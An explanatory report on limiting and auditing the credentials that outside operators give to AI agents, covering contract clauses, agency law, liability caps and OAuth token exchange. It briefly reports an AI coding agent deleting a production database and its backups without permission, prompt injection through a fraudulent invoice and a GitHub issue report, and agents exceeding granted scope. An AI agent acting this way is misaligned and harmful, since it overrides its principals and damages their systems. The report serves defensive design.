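# Scoping and auditing the delegated credentials of autonomous AI agents

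## Four contract terms for outside operators, and what an AI agent changes

Delegated access is access to a computer system that its owner lends to an outsider for a purpose. For example, a bookkeeping firm may post entries in a client's ledger, or a maintenance contractor may log in to a client's servers. The client usually protects itself with four contract terms: the outsider gets only the access the task needs, does not test what else the system would allow, submits to monitoring and audit, and asks before passing the access on. Lawyers drafted these terms with human staff in mind. Some outside companies now do the work with AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that choose and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Scoping an agent's credentials means limiting what it can do with the borrowed access, and auditing them means establishing afterwards what it did and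 on whose authority.

In an invented example, a retailer receives 500 supplier invoices a month and hires an outside company to reconcile them by comparing each invoice with the order and the delivery and marking it as matched or disputed. The company is not allowed to make payments. The retailer's accounts system offers 40 operations, and the known steps of the job need five: reading an invoice, reading the purchase order, reading the delivery record, reading the supplier's record, and entering the result. The other 35 include making a payment, changing a supplier's bank details and creating a new user.

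The retailer is the grantor, the party that owns the access and lends part of it, and the outside company is the operator. The retailer issues the operator a credential, which is a password, key or token that the accounts system accepts as proof of a right to access. The credential is based on a grant, the recorded permission that specifies who may do what, for whom and until when. This grant might allow the operator to reconcile supplier invoices for the retailer until the end of the year. The scope of the grant is the set of operations and resources it covers, here five operations on supplier invoices.

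A credential can allow more than the grant behind it. If the accounts system issues only one kind of key, an operator with a grant for five operations will have access to all 40. In *Create more granular accounting scopes*, a request on the feedback forum of the online accounting software company Xero, a user complained that nobody could let a program handle sales invoices without also giving it every bank transaction. The before-and-after table in *Xero Scopes*, a guide from the software integration firm Apideck, shows that a single scope covered invoices, payments and bank transactions. Xero is now splitting up that scope, and its *Granular Scopes* advises developers to move most of their users to the narrower scopes before September 2027. However, scopes in Xero add up, so when a user re-authorises an old connection, it keeps the broad scope and gains the narrow one.

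### The terms and their usual wording

The most familiar legal wording in Europe for the limit to the task is in the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 28 governs any company (a "processor") that handles personal data on behalf of another (the "controller"). Supplier invoices name contact persons and sole traders, so the retailer's contract would normally fall under it. The contract must set out the subject, duration and purpose of the work, and the processor may handle the data "only on documented instructions from the controller". A processor that breaks the rules by deciding the purposes and means itself is legally treated as a controller for that processing. These terms restrict what the operator does with the data, but they do not by themselves restrict what the credential can open. An operator whose credential allows 40 operations but who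 uses only five has kept to its instructions.

Least privilege closes that gap by limiting access to what the task needs, for only as long as the task needs it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) contains the classic statement of the principle, as the sixth of eight design principles. It requires every program and every user to work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason is to limit damage, since an accident or error reaches only as far as the privileges behind it. The principle also makes audits easier, because when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that hold it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared it to the military rule of need-to-know. They did not treat it as absolute, but saw a design that breaks it as a sign of possible trouble that deserves careful review.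 In the invoice case, a credential for five operations still lets a careless clerk mark the wrong invoice as matched, but does not let the clerk pay it.

Probing means testing what a system will allow, beyond what the task and the stated grant call for. A clerk who presses the payment button to see whether it works is probing, even if no money moves. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that mistakes that open an unwanted path into a system go unnoticed in normal use, because normal use rarely includes attempts on improper paths. They added that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all found a way to unauthorised information. A grantor therefore has to assume that its own system contains such paths, and the reason to forbid probing is that the system's safety depends partly on nobody looking for them.

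Published wording for this term is easiest to find in acceptable-use policies, the rules that a software company sets for its customers. Atlassian's *Acceptable Use Policy* lists "probing, scanning, or testing the vulnerability of any system or network" that hosts its services among the things the company may treat as a compromise of security, unless it has expressly permitted the assessment. Cisco's *Cloud Services Acceptable Use Policy* similarly bans probing any system without authorisation. Both are mainly about hunting for technical weaknesses. The clerk at the payment button is doing something milder, trying out the permissions of a valid account. Arctic Wolf's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2019) comes closer to covering that, because it forbids customers to use, or try to use, parts of the service to which the company has not given them access. Even people can be unsure what such a ban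 covers. In Linode's *Clarification of the acceptable use policy regarding statement 4*, a thread on the hosting company's forum, a customer pointed out that the ban on vulnerability testing never defined the phrase, and asked how far it went.

Monitoring and audit rights protect the grantor against breaches it would otherwise never hear of, and the other three terms are hard to enforce without them. Under Article 28 of the GDPR, the processor must provide all the information needed to demonstrate compliance and must "allow for and contribute to audits, including inspections". Banks and insurers work under a stronger version, the European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which regulates how financial companies buy computing services. Where a service supports a critical or important function, Article 30 requires the contract to include a right to monitor the provider on an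 ongoing basis, with "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit". If an inspection would affect the rights of the provider's other clients, the parties may agree on other forms of assurance. DORA does not bind a retailer, but a retailer can borrow its wording.

An audit right is only as useful as the audit trail, the records used to establish who did what and under which grant. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computer systems rarely relied on reliably recording a breach instead of preventing it, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage to a file and the record of the tampering.

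The last term is consent to sub-delegation, which means passing some or all of one's access to a further person, company or AI agent. It protects the grantor from having its access passed to parties it has never vetted, as when an operator sends half of a retailer's invoices to another firm in a busy month. Under Article 28 a processor may not bring in another processor "without prior specific or general written authorisation of the controller". The retailer can give specific authorisation for a named company or general authorisation for the practice. Under a general authorisation, the operator must announce each addition or replacement so that the retailer can object. The operator must also bind the new processor by contract to the same data protection duties, and it remains fully liable to the retailer if the new processor fails to meet them. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915*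 (European Commission, 2021) supplies standard clauses for Article 28 contracts, so companies don't have to draft these terms from scratch.

DORA also requires the contract to state whether the provider may subcontract a critical or important function, and on what conditions. Before signing, the financial company must assess whether a long or complex chain of subcontractors would weaken its ability to monitor the work.

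These terms provide some of the protection that the computer would otherwise need to. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder listed contracts, along with ignorance and barbed wire, among the external mechanisms that can supply part of the protection a system needs.

### The confused deputy

All four terms address an operator who might overstep. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a case in which the holder of the access did not overstep, but records were still destroyed. It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates other programs into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer gave the name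 of Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because of its licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records. Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the customer's rights, but no way to specify which one to use for which file. Its code had been correct until it received the licence.

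Tymshare first added a command that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred a capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The customer would then have had to give the compiler a token for the billing file, which the customer did not have. "Confused deputy" has since become the standard name for a program that has legitimate access and can be tricked into using it by someone who has none.

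### From the clerk to the agent

Suppose the operator replaces its clerk with an AI agent. It gives the agent the credential, the goal of reconciling the month's invoices, and a way to call the accounts system. The contract with the retailer stays the same, but four assumptions behind it become weaker.

The retailer could count five operations because it knew the steps. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of recent research, observe that an agent's plan is often incomplete at the moment of delegation. In conventional software the programmer fixes the sequence of calls in the code, whereas an agent composes it while running, from text that mixes its instructions with whatever it has just read. It may discover that it needs a resource only after seeing the result of an earlier step. Suppose an invoice does not match its order because the supplier has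 issued a credit note. A clerk would ask somebody, but the agent may look for the credit note itself, which would be a sixth operation. Unless the retailer foresaw this, the agent either fails on that invoice or already holds more access than the known steps required. A correct result at the end of the month does not show that the agent stayed within its grant, because it can complete the task by a route the grant never covered.

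Teams tend to grant wider access because it is convenient. ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access*, an article by a manager at JumpCloud, describes how this usually happens. A team wants to prove that an agent is useful, so it connects the agent through an existing service account (one that belongs to a program rather than a person). The pilot then becomes the production system with the original token still active. JumpCloud sells identity management, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, and the article names no company where this happened. Still, Xero's customers had to grant too much access even before any AI agent was involved, because there was no narrower option.

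The contract also relies on somebody knowing its terms and fearing its penalties. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a document with "Top Secret" printed on it. The label cannot stop a reader from passing the document on, but it gives notice of a restriction backed by severe penalties. The invoice clerk may never have seen the retailer's contract, but the operator signed it, trained the clerk accordingly, and could dismiss a clerk who ignored the training. An operator can put the same rules into an agent's instructions, and the agent may well follow them, but it has no job to lose and no money to pay damages. Any remaining deterrence acts on the operator, who chooses and configures the agent.

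The value of that depends on how much careful configuration determines what the agent does, which was a smaller worry with a trained clerk. Several governments and other bodies have published model clauses for AI purchases. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*, a guide for procurement teams, lists some of them and warns that even the most stringent contract is no failsafe.

Hardy's problem is worse with an AI agent. A customer could mislead the Tymshare compiler only through the file name they supplied. An agent that reconciles invoices reads text that outsiders wrote, and any of it might affect what the agent does next. A dishonest supplier could add a line to an invoice asking the reader to update the supplier's bank details before matching. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post by a company that sells code-security tools, predicts that AI agents will multiply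 confusable deputies "at superhuman rates". ITPro reports that researchers have demonstrated the weakness by using a routine issue report to manipulate GitHub's agent workflows into publishing information from private repositories.

People fall for false bank details too. The narrow scope helps whether a person or an agent reads the request, because the five operations do not include changing bank details. If the job did require such changes, ITPro would put them behind an approval gate, where a person must confirm the action before it goes ahead.

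Audit rights also assume that each name in a log refers to one actor. Saltzer and Schroeder call the entity that receives an authorisation a "principal", and define it as the unit of accountability. They call a principal that several individuals share a "protection group". Agents can make this kind of sharing common. If every invoice takes each of the five operations once, the retailer's log grows by 2,500 entries a month, all under the operator's name. Some may come from a clerk who still handles disputes, some from the agent, and some from a sub-agent (an AI agent that another AI agent starts or instructs to do part of a task). The retailer can demand to see every entry, but it cannot tell which of them made it unless the credential itself names the agent, as it would under several recent proposals.

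Few companies seem ready for this. ITPro cites a JumpCloud survey of 800 IT leaders in Britain and the United States, in which non-human identities outnumbered employees in 83% of organisations, and 21% had controls to govern them. JumpCloud sells such controls, so its figures are better evidence of a widespread gap than of its exact size.

Finally, the consent procedure is designed for helpers that are taken on rarely and deliberately. Notice and a chance to object make sense when the helper is a company hired under a contract and the retailer has some days to consider it. An agent, however, might start a sub-agent for one difficult invoice and finish with it a minute later. It might also send a scanned invoice to another company's text-recognition service. Zhou and Zhang give a similar example of an assistant that can process records locally or through a hosted service, and point out that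 using the hosted service discloses the records to another party. The choice of tool is then also a decision about who sees the data, and permission to read a document need not include permission to transmit it.

Under Article 28, an outside service that handles personal data from the invoices is probably "another processor", but a sub-agent on the operator's own machines hardly is, since no other company is involved. Withdrawing consent also gets harder, because a delegated agent can keep working after the agent that started it has changed its plan.

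People who work on the problem differ over where to set the main limits on an agent. Some would keep them in the contract with the operator, some would give each agent its own identity and a recorded grant, and others would check every action outside the agent before it takes effect. They disagree on four questions: whether anyone can know in advance which permissions a task needs, whether a ban on probing holds for an agent pursuing a goal, whether monitoring and audit rights can show who authorised what, and who must consent when an agent passes on its authority.

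## The case for relying on the contract with the operator

The retailer in the example hired a company, not an AI agent, and that company, the operator, promised to reconcile invoices, make no payments and ask before passing the access on. People who would keep the main limits in the contract argue that these promises concern what happens to the retailer's accounts, so they cover whatever the operator uses to do the work, whether that is a clerk, a spreadsheet or a language model. If a payment goes out through the operator's credential, the operator has broken its promise, and the retailer can say so without knowing how the software produced the payment.

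There are practical reasons for this view too. The operator chooses the model, writes its instructions and connects its tools, so it is well placed to prevent mistakes, and it has money and a reputation to lose. Narrow credentials depend on the maker of the accounts system, as Xero's customers found, but a contract does not. A contract can also cover conduct that no credential can control. Once the agent has read an invoice, the accounts system cannot stop the operator from keeping a copy and using the prices to advise a competitor, but a confidentiality clause can make the operator liable for doing so. If all this is right, the four old terms need little more than sharper drafting to cover software that picks its own steps.

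### Instrument or legal agent

A legal agent is a person or company with legal authority to act for another, called the principal. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" differently, for whoever receives an authorisation.) The usual American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement allows only a "person" to be a principal or a legal agent, meaning an individual, an organisation, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and owe duties. A computer program cannot hold rights or owe duties, so the Restatement classes programs, along with animals and inanimate objects, as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

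The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group backed by the Ministry of Justice, reached a similar position in its July 2026 statement on liability for harm caused by AI under English law. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) quotes its conclusion that having AI as the subject of a contract "poses no special difficulty". A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports that the taskforce expects contract to be the main way of allocating liability, with negligence applying where the parties have agreed nothing. The statement does not bind any court, although Mishcon de Reya expects judges to consider it.

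Employers are normally liable for their employees' negligence even if they were careful themselves, which is called vicarious liability. In the same statement, the taskforce concluded that this cannot arise from an AI tool, because the tool is not a person who could be liable in the first place. So if the operator's clerk carelessly marks a false invoice as matched, the retailer can hold the operator responsible. If an AI agent does it, a retailer suing in negligence would usually have to show that people at the operator were careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent. (The taskforce makes an exception for certain duties that nobody can delegate, such as an employer's duty to provide a safe system of work.) The contract therefore matters more, because a plain promise about the result can spare the retailer from having to prove carelessness.

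Powell thinks the Restatement is out of date. It describes programs as instruments "at present", and Powell argues that its drafters had in mind software that only follows its programming, whereas newer systems respond to events that nobody anticipated. Powell would recognise such systems as persons for the purposes of agency law, either directly or through companies they control. Scholz (2017), in *Algorithmic Contracts*, more modestly proposes using the term "constructive agents" for algorithms that have as much responsibility in making contracts as a human representative would. The company using them would then count as having authorised or ratified the contracts they make.

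Scholz's rule would still bind the company behind the software. Powell's might leave the retailer worse off if the "person" that owed it damages turned out to be a program without assets. When Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer that a discount was available, the airline similarly suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, cite the case and warn that legal personhood for software could bring liability shields and erode accountability.

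### Actual and apparent authority

Treating the AI agent as an instrument settles who answers for it, but not how much the operator was allowed to do with it. Lawyers treat that as a question of authority. Actual authority covers what the principal expressly permits and what the legal agent reasonably understands the principal to want. Desai and Riedl give the example of an assistant who is told at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although other carriers would have charged $100 or $75. The assistant probably had implied authority to do this, since the boss stressed the urgency and did not mention cost.

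If the contract says only "reconcile supplier invoices", a clerk who opens a credit note that explains a mismatched invoice is probably within the operator's implied authority, but a clerk who changes the supplier's bank details is not. An AI agent has no reasonable understanding to examine, so the test is presumably whether the operator could reasonably have believed that the retailer agreed to its software doing this. Specific instructions leave less room for implied authority, so opening the credit note would be a breach if the contract listed five other operations and excluded everything else. Such a contract gives the retailer more certainty about what the agent may do, but the agent will finish fewer invoices.

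Apparent authority protects outsiders. According to Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won't Be Testifying—You Will* (2026), it exists when the principal's own conduct leads a third party to reasonably believe that someone has authority. Suppose the retailer tells its suppliers to send all invoice queries to the operator, and the AI agent tells one supplier that the retailer will pay a disputed bill in full. The contract forbids such promises, but the supplier has never seen it. The retailer might have to honour the promise and then claim the money from the operator.

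The retailer can also lose its right to object by waiting. A principal who knows the facts and accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act ratifies it, so the law treats the act as authorised from the start. If the agent agrees a discount in return for early payment, the retailer cannot knowingly take the discount and then refuse to meet the deadline. Venable cautions that US courts have not yet decided how far these doctrines apply when an AI agent exceeds its set limits.

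Desai and Riedl agree with the contract camp that AI agents are tools, but they would use agency law only by analogy, as a specification of harms that engineers should prevent. Much of the prevention would come from APIs, the interfaces through which one program calls another. For example, an AI agent cannot buy anything from a shop whose interface rejects the order. Engineers can also build software so that it has to report certain information to its user, whereas a human representative under the same duty has "great room to disobey". For the rest, they suggest training agents to respect something like the duty of loyalty that a legal agent owes. This supports the legal premise of the contract view but weakens its conclusion, because the interface would keep the agent within bounds, while the contract would determine who has to build the interface and who pays if nobody does.

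### Clauses drafted for AI agents

Several law firms have published clauses or drafting advice for AI agents, mostly for customers that buy an agent or have one built. Mayer Brown's *Key Contract Issues in Agentic AI Implementation and Integration Deals* (2026) distinguishes that situation from outsourcing, in which a provider uses AI agents to run a business process. The retailer is outsourcing, so it would have to adapt the clauses and put the operator in the vendor's place. The advice is good evidence of what careful lawyers now ask for, but not evidence that any of the clauses has restrained an agent or helped anyone recover a loss.

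The most demanding proposal concerns changes to the agent's tools and permissions. Lander & Rogers' *Agentic AI contracts* opens with PocketOS, a company that supplies software to rental businesses. In April 2026 its founder announced that an AI coding agent had deleted the company's production database and all the backups on the same storage, without asking anyone. PocketOS had to restart from a three-month-old backup. The law firm proposes treating the agent's tools and permissions as controlled configuration, as strictly as companies treat changes to their networks. Before the agent gets access to another database or tool, a designated member of the customer's staff has to approve it, ideally in writing. If the vendor can add capabilities remotely, it must give notice, obtain consent and reverse any change it made without approval. Under such a clause the operator would have to wait for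 the retailer's approval before giving its agent a sixth operation or connecting it to a text-recognition service, even to clear a backlog.

Lander & Rogers would also attach a list of prohibited actions, such as deleting data or altering audit logs, and make acceptance conditional on "negative testing", in which the vendor must demonstrate that the agent refuses improper requests. The retailer could plant an invoice containing a request to change the supplier's bank details, and accept the service only if the agent does not change them. Mayer Brown adds that one successful test proves little, because the same agent may behave differently the next time, and suggests measuring performance over an agreed set of cases.

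The law firm Bristows advises ranking permissions by the consequences of using them, since reading a record is much less dangerous than sending a message or making a transaction. The contract would require stricter authorisation for more serious actions. It would also set out what behaviour the parties expect, and who is responsible if the agent stays within its technical permissions but goes outside what the customer intended. This can happen when an operator holds a key to 40 operations for a job that needs five. Vorys' *Agentic AI* offers wording for a four-level ranking, which the retailer might fill in as follows.

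| Level in the Vorys wording | What the agent may do | Possible use in the invoice contract |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Act by itself | Read the four kinds of record; mark small invoices as matched |
| Recommend | Suggest an action but not carry it out | Suggest that the retailer ask a supplier for a missing credit note |
| Human approval | Act once a person has approved | Mark an invoice above €10,000 as matched |
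| Prohibited | Neither act nor recommend | Make a payment, change bank details, create a user |

Vorys also proposes barring the agent from some actions entirely, including accepting another company's online terms on the customer's behalf. Its draft indemnity makes the provider cover losses from an unauthorised action, but only if the provider broke the agreement or if safeguards under its control failed.

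Other firms concentrate on supervision. Mayer Brown would have the contract state which decisions the agent may make and where a person must review them. The customer would set the policy on data, systems and actions, and both sides would have to approve material changes to the agent's permissions, instructions and underlying model. The customer would also receive the agent's logs, instructions and model version, including for some time after the contract ends. Morgan Lewis' *Contracts for AI Agent Development and Implementation (Part 2)* describes "kill-switch" rights, which let the customer suspend the agent immediately even if the vendor disagrees, and a "shadow mode" in which the agent works alongside the existing process without affecting it. For example, a clerk and the agent might both reconcile every invoice for a month, with only the clerk's results going into the accounts. Clifford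 Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026) advises companies with weak contractual protection to reconsider giving an agent high-stakes decisions, and to configure it to prevent irreversible actions.

Many of these clauses oblige the vendor to build technical controls, such as an approval gate, a log or an off switch. At its best, then, the contract approach complements these controls by making a solvent company responsible for having them. The retailer still depends on the operator's word that the controls exist and work, unless it tests them itself.

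### What "knowingly" can mean for software

In another Vorys clause, the provider agrees to configure and operate the service so that the agent "cannot knowingly exceed" its authorisation, its spending limit, the systems and data it may reach, or any approval requirement. The word "knowingly" keeps this from being a strict promise about what the agent can do, because somebody has to establish knowledge, and it is hard to say whose knowledge counts.

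The knowledge that matters can hardly be the agent's. In Singapore, the cryptocurrency exchange Quoine tried to escape the consequences of trades between computer programs by arguing that the trades rested on a mistake. The judges had to decide who could have known of any mistake. The trial judge, whom Daley (2019) quotes, found that the programs had "no mind of their own" and looked instead at what their programmer had known at the relevant time. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* reports that the appeal judges also considered the programmer's knowledge relevant, because an algorithm generally does only what it is programmed to do.

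That reasoning suits fixed programs, but *Explainable machine learning*, published by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, doubts that it suits decisions made by machine learning. The person who set up the invoice agent in January did not know that it would open a credit note in March. If that person's knowledge is what counts, the operator could nearly always say truthfully that nobody knew, and the clause would protect the retailer only against deliberate misconduct.

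Under a third reading, an act would be "knowing" if the agent's instructions contained the limit and the agent crossed it anyway. The retailer could check that, provided the operator keeps the instructions. But an operator that never wrote the limits down would then never be in breach. The agent's own explanation would not help much either. Lander & Rogers report that the PocketOS agent "confessed" to breaking its rules, but a language model's later account of a deletion is not a record of what led to it.

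SCL quotes a confident remark from the UK Supreme Court that courts will be able to identify the governing mind of robots when they need to. The retailer does not have to wait for that. It can leave knowledge out of the clause and tie the breach to records that it holds itself:

> (1) The operator will use the retailer's credential only for the operations in Schedule A, and only to reconcile the retailer's supplier invoices. (2) Any other operation completed with the credential is a breach by the operator, whether a person or software carried it out, and regardless of what anyone knew or intended. (3) Schedule A changes only when the retailer's finance manager signs and dates the change. A change does not cover earlier operations. (4) The log of the retailer's accounts system is evidence of which operations took place. The operator will record the invoice number for each operation and supply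 that record within five working days of a request.

To check for a breach, someone at the retailer filters the five permitted operations out of the month's 2,500 log entries. Any remaining entry is a breach unless the finance manager had already signed a change allowing it. The retailer can then use the operator's own record to test whether the permitted operations relate to real invoices. However, an agent that marks a false invoice as matched has still used a permitted operation, so the retailer needs a separate standard for accuracy. The log also doesn't show what the operator did with the data after reading it, and the clause doesn't cover attempts that the system refused.

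Operators may resist such a strict promise. Lander & Rogers expect vendors to reject blanket liability for how an agent performs its functions, but to accept liability for duties they can control, such as monitoring, testing and keeping backups. The rewritten clause is closer to a duty of this kind, because the operator can put its own software between the agent and the accounts system and block the other 35 operations there. However, if the retailer handed over a key to 40 operations when it could have issued a narrower one, the operator can fairly argue that the retailer controlled part of the risk too. Mayer Brown recommends aligning responsibility with control, which supports that argument.

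### Whom the damages deter

Desai and Riedl object that the sanctions of agency law fail for an AI agent because software "is not cognizant of penalties" in the way a person is. But contract damages are meant to influence the operator. As long as the operator expects to pay for its agent's mistakes, it has a reason to buy a better model, connect fewer tools and watch the logs.

Liability caps weaken that expectation. Clifford Chance finds that technology contracts commonly limit the supplier's total liability to the fees and exclude lost profits, lost data and indirect losses, which are the losses a faulty agent is most likely to cause. In a hypothetical case, the operator charges a retailer €2,000 a month, and the contract caps the operator's liability at one year's fees, or €24,000. If the agent follows instructions in a fraudulent invoice and changes a supplier's bank details, and the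 retailer then pays €300,000 to the fraudster, the retailer can recover at most 8% of its loss from the operator.

The cap also weakens the operator's incentive to prevent the accident. If *p* is the yearly chance of the accident, *L* the loss and *C* the cap, the expected loss is *p* × *L*, but the operator expects to pay only *p* times the smaller of *L* and *C*. With a 1% chance, the expected loss is €3,000 a year and the operator's expected bill is €240. A safeguard that costs €1,000 a year and removes the risk would save the two companies together an average of €2,000 a year, but an operator that considered only damages would not buy it. It may still buy the safeguard to keep its customers, but that incentive comes from its reputation rather than the contract.

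Lawyers can set a higher liability cap, which Mayer Brown calls a "super cap", for particular kinds of harm. A limit of €300,000 for operations outside Schedule A would restore the incentive here, provided the operator could pay. Mayer Brown warns that the fees may be small compared with the possible harm and that neither side can model the risk well, so negotiations over liability may determine the structure of the whole deal.

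The operator often has a weak contract with its own suppliers. Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* observes that vendors of AI agents still accept minimal risk for the performance of their products, and Lander & Rogers doubt that small developers can pass their obligations up to the large companies whose models they use. An operator that promises the retailer full compensation may therefore have to bear the whole loss. That gives it more reason to be careful, but a small company might become insolvent. Hunton's *"Rogue" AI Agents* argues that vendors should not be able to sell agents as ready for business use while disclaiming responsibility for the agents' unauthorised actions. That is a negotiating position, and a retailer that spends €24,000 a year may not have the bargaining power to insist on it.

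All of this assumes that the retailer notices the breach and pursues it. Stoel Rives' *Securing and Contracting Agentic AI* argues that excellent clauses can make matters worse by creating a "Potemkin village" that makes the customer feel safe. It points out that most contracts sit in a file until a dispute begins. To benefit from its clauses, a customer has to follow updates to the model, check every connection to other systems, know how to switch the agent off, and make sure that the logs arrive on time and in enough detail to act on. Stoel Rives still recommends negotiating for independent audits and reviewing the contract at least once a year, but criticizes customers who obtain these rights and then assign nobody to use them.

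Weak enforcement further lowers the operator's expected bill in the calculation above. If the retailer would discover and pursue only one breach in five, the bill falls from €240 to €48. A stolen €300,000 would be noticed sooner or later, so weak enforcement matters most for breaches that don't show up in the accounts, such as an agent reading customer records unrelated to invoices. The rewritten clause helps with these, because filtering a log once a month takes little work. Still, a monthly check could find a changed bank account weeks after the money had gone. Morgan Lewis' kill switch would be faster, but only if someone at the retailer was watching at the time.

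## The case for giving each agent its own identity and a recorded grant

A kill switch is most useful when the retailer can tell which software to stop. Suppose the operator has a clerk and an AI agent who log in to the accounts system with the same password, and the retailer notices customer records being opened from that account at night. The retailer can change the password, but that locks out the clerk too. The contract makes the operator liable no matter who opened the records, but it gives the retailer no way to shut out only the agent.

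Some people therefore think that limits on agents first fail when an agent borrows a person's login. The agent can then do everything that person can, and the accounts system cannot apply a stricter rule to it because both appear as the same user. These people propose giving each agent its own identity, and a credential that names both the agent and the person it acts for. The retailer could then let its finance manager make payments but block payments by an agent acting for her. It could also withdraw the agent's access at nine in the morning without interrupting the clerk's work.

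*Back to the Future*, a blog post by two identity specialists at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that people have quickly got used to giving agents their personal and company credentials. Many also run an agent on their own computer under their own user account, so the agent appears to be them and has all their access. NIST argues that organisations should instead treat agents as "first-class entities" with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, tied to whoever operates them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, also argues that delegated authority should replace impersonation. An agent would have to prove what its user had delegated to it and remain distinguishable from that user.

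### How OAuth lends access without a password

Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth, maintained by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is a standard for granting access without sharing a password. It has been around for nearly two decades (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*), and anyone who has let an application read their calendar has probably used it.

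In the invoice example, the retailer's finance manager wants to let the operator's software perform the five operations. The software sends her browser to an authorization server, which issues tokens for the accounts system. She logs in there, so the operator never sees her password. The server lists the operations the software has requested, and she agrees. The server keeps a record of her consent, called the grant, and sends a one-time code back through her browser. The software swaps the code for an access token, a string of data that it attaches to every call. The accounts system checks the token and can refuse any operation outside the token's scope. If the finance manager changes her mind, she can cancel the grant without changing her password.

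South considers OAuth adequate for simple cases, such as a company's agent using the company's own tools while an employee waits for the result. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting language models to tools, originally had no authentication, but its developers have since settled on OAuth 2.1, the draft successor to OAuth 2.0. However, an ordinary OAuth token identifies the finance manager and the operator's software, which may be running twenty agents, and doesn't show which agent made a call.

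### Token exchange, step by step

Token exchange, which the IETF standardised in 2020 as RFC 8693, can add the missing name. The agent first needs a token of its own. The operator's computers can issue one using SPIFFE, a framework that NIST recommends for giving running programs a cryptographic identity. The retailer must also have set up its authorization server to accept identities that the operator issues. On a Monday morning, invoice agent 7 then starts work:

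1. The agent sends the authorization server two tokens. The "subject token" represents the finance manager's consent, and the "actor token" proves that the sender is invoice agent 7.
2. In the same request, the agent specifies which system it wants to use and which operations it needs. It can ask for fewer than the finance manager approved.
3. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that the retailer's rules allow this agent to act for the finance manager.
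4. The server issues a new token that lasts ten minutes.
5. The agent attaches the new token to its calls, and the accounts system checks the server's signature, the expiry time and the scope before it carries out each one.

The contents of the new token might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "retailer/finance-manager",
  "act":   { "sub": "operator/invoice-agent-7" },
  "scope": "invoice.read order.read delivery.read supplier.read match.write",
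  "aud":   "retailer-accounts",
  "exp":   1793610600
}
```

The "sub" field (for "subject") identifies the person whose authority the agent is using, and "act" (for "actor") identifies the agent. The "scope" field lists the five operations, and "aud" (for "audience") restricts the token to the retailer's accounts system. The "exp" field gives the expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970, which here is 9:10 a.m. on 2 November 2026. Because the server has signed the token, the agent can't add a sixth operation or another hour without invalidating the signature.

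Without the "act" field, this would be impersonation. The accounts system could not distinguish the agent from the finance manager, and would record that she had marked 500 invoices as matched. RFC 8693 permits both impersonation and delegation, so a company that adopts token exchange still has to choose delegation. With the "act" field, the accounts system can record both names and apply rules to the combination. For example, it could reject any payment requested with a token that contains an "act" field, whoever the subject is.

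An optional field called "may_act" restricts who can make the exchange in the first place. When the finance manager gives her consent, the server can write into her token that only invoice agent 7 may act for her. If another of the operator's agents got hold of that token and tried to exchange it, the server would not find that agent's name and would refuse. The "may_act" field therefore belongs in the token that the agent hands in, and "act" in the token that it gets back. (The standard also allows one "act" field inside another, for work that passes through several agents.)

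The short lifetime limits the damage from a mistake or a theft. A thief could use this token for at most ten minutes, compared with up to a year for a key that the retailer issued in January and that works until December. But a six-hour job then needs 36 exchanges. South warns that long tasks can outlive their first token, so developers need a way to renew tokens that doesn't quietly turn a temporary permission into a permanent one.

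### Narrower tokens that are harder to steal

The scope "match.write" lets the agent enter a result for any invoice in the system. Rich Authorization Requests, published in 2023 as RFC 9396, allow software to ask for one action on one resource. NIST attributes their creation to concern about static, coarse scopes. The agent's request includes a structured description instead of a single word:

```
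"authorization_details": [{
  "type":       "invoice_result",
  "actions":    ["mark_matched"],
  "identifier": "INV-2044"
}]
```

If the server grants this, the agent can mark invoice INV-2044 as matched but cannot act on INV-2045. The maker of an accounts system can define further fields for each type of request, such as a maximum amount. If the finance manager had to approve 500 such requests a month, she would soon stop reading them, so the server would have to issue most of these tokens under a standing rule, for instance that the invoice must belong to the current month.

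Payment cards provide a working example of the same idea. In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that shops and makes bookings for its user. The payments company Stripe announced that Muse can pay directly at more than a million businesses that accept Link, Stripe's digital wallet. For other shops, Link issues a single-use virtual card that covers only the approved purchase, so a shop that later leaks the card number exposes very little.

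Most access tokens have no such protection against copying. Flanagan compares them to cash because whoever holds one can use it. NIST adds that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

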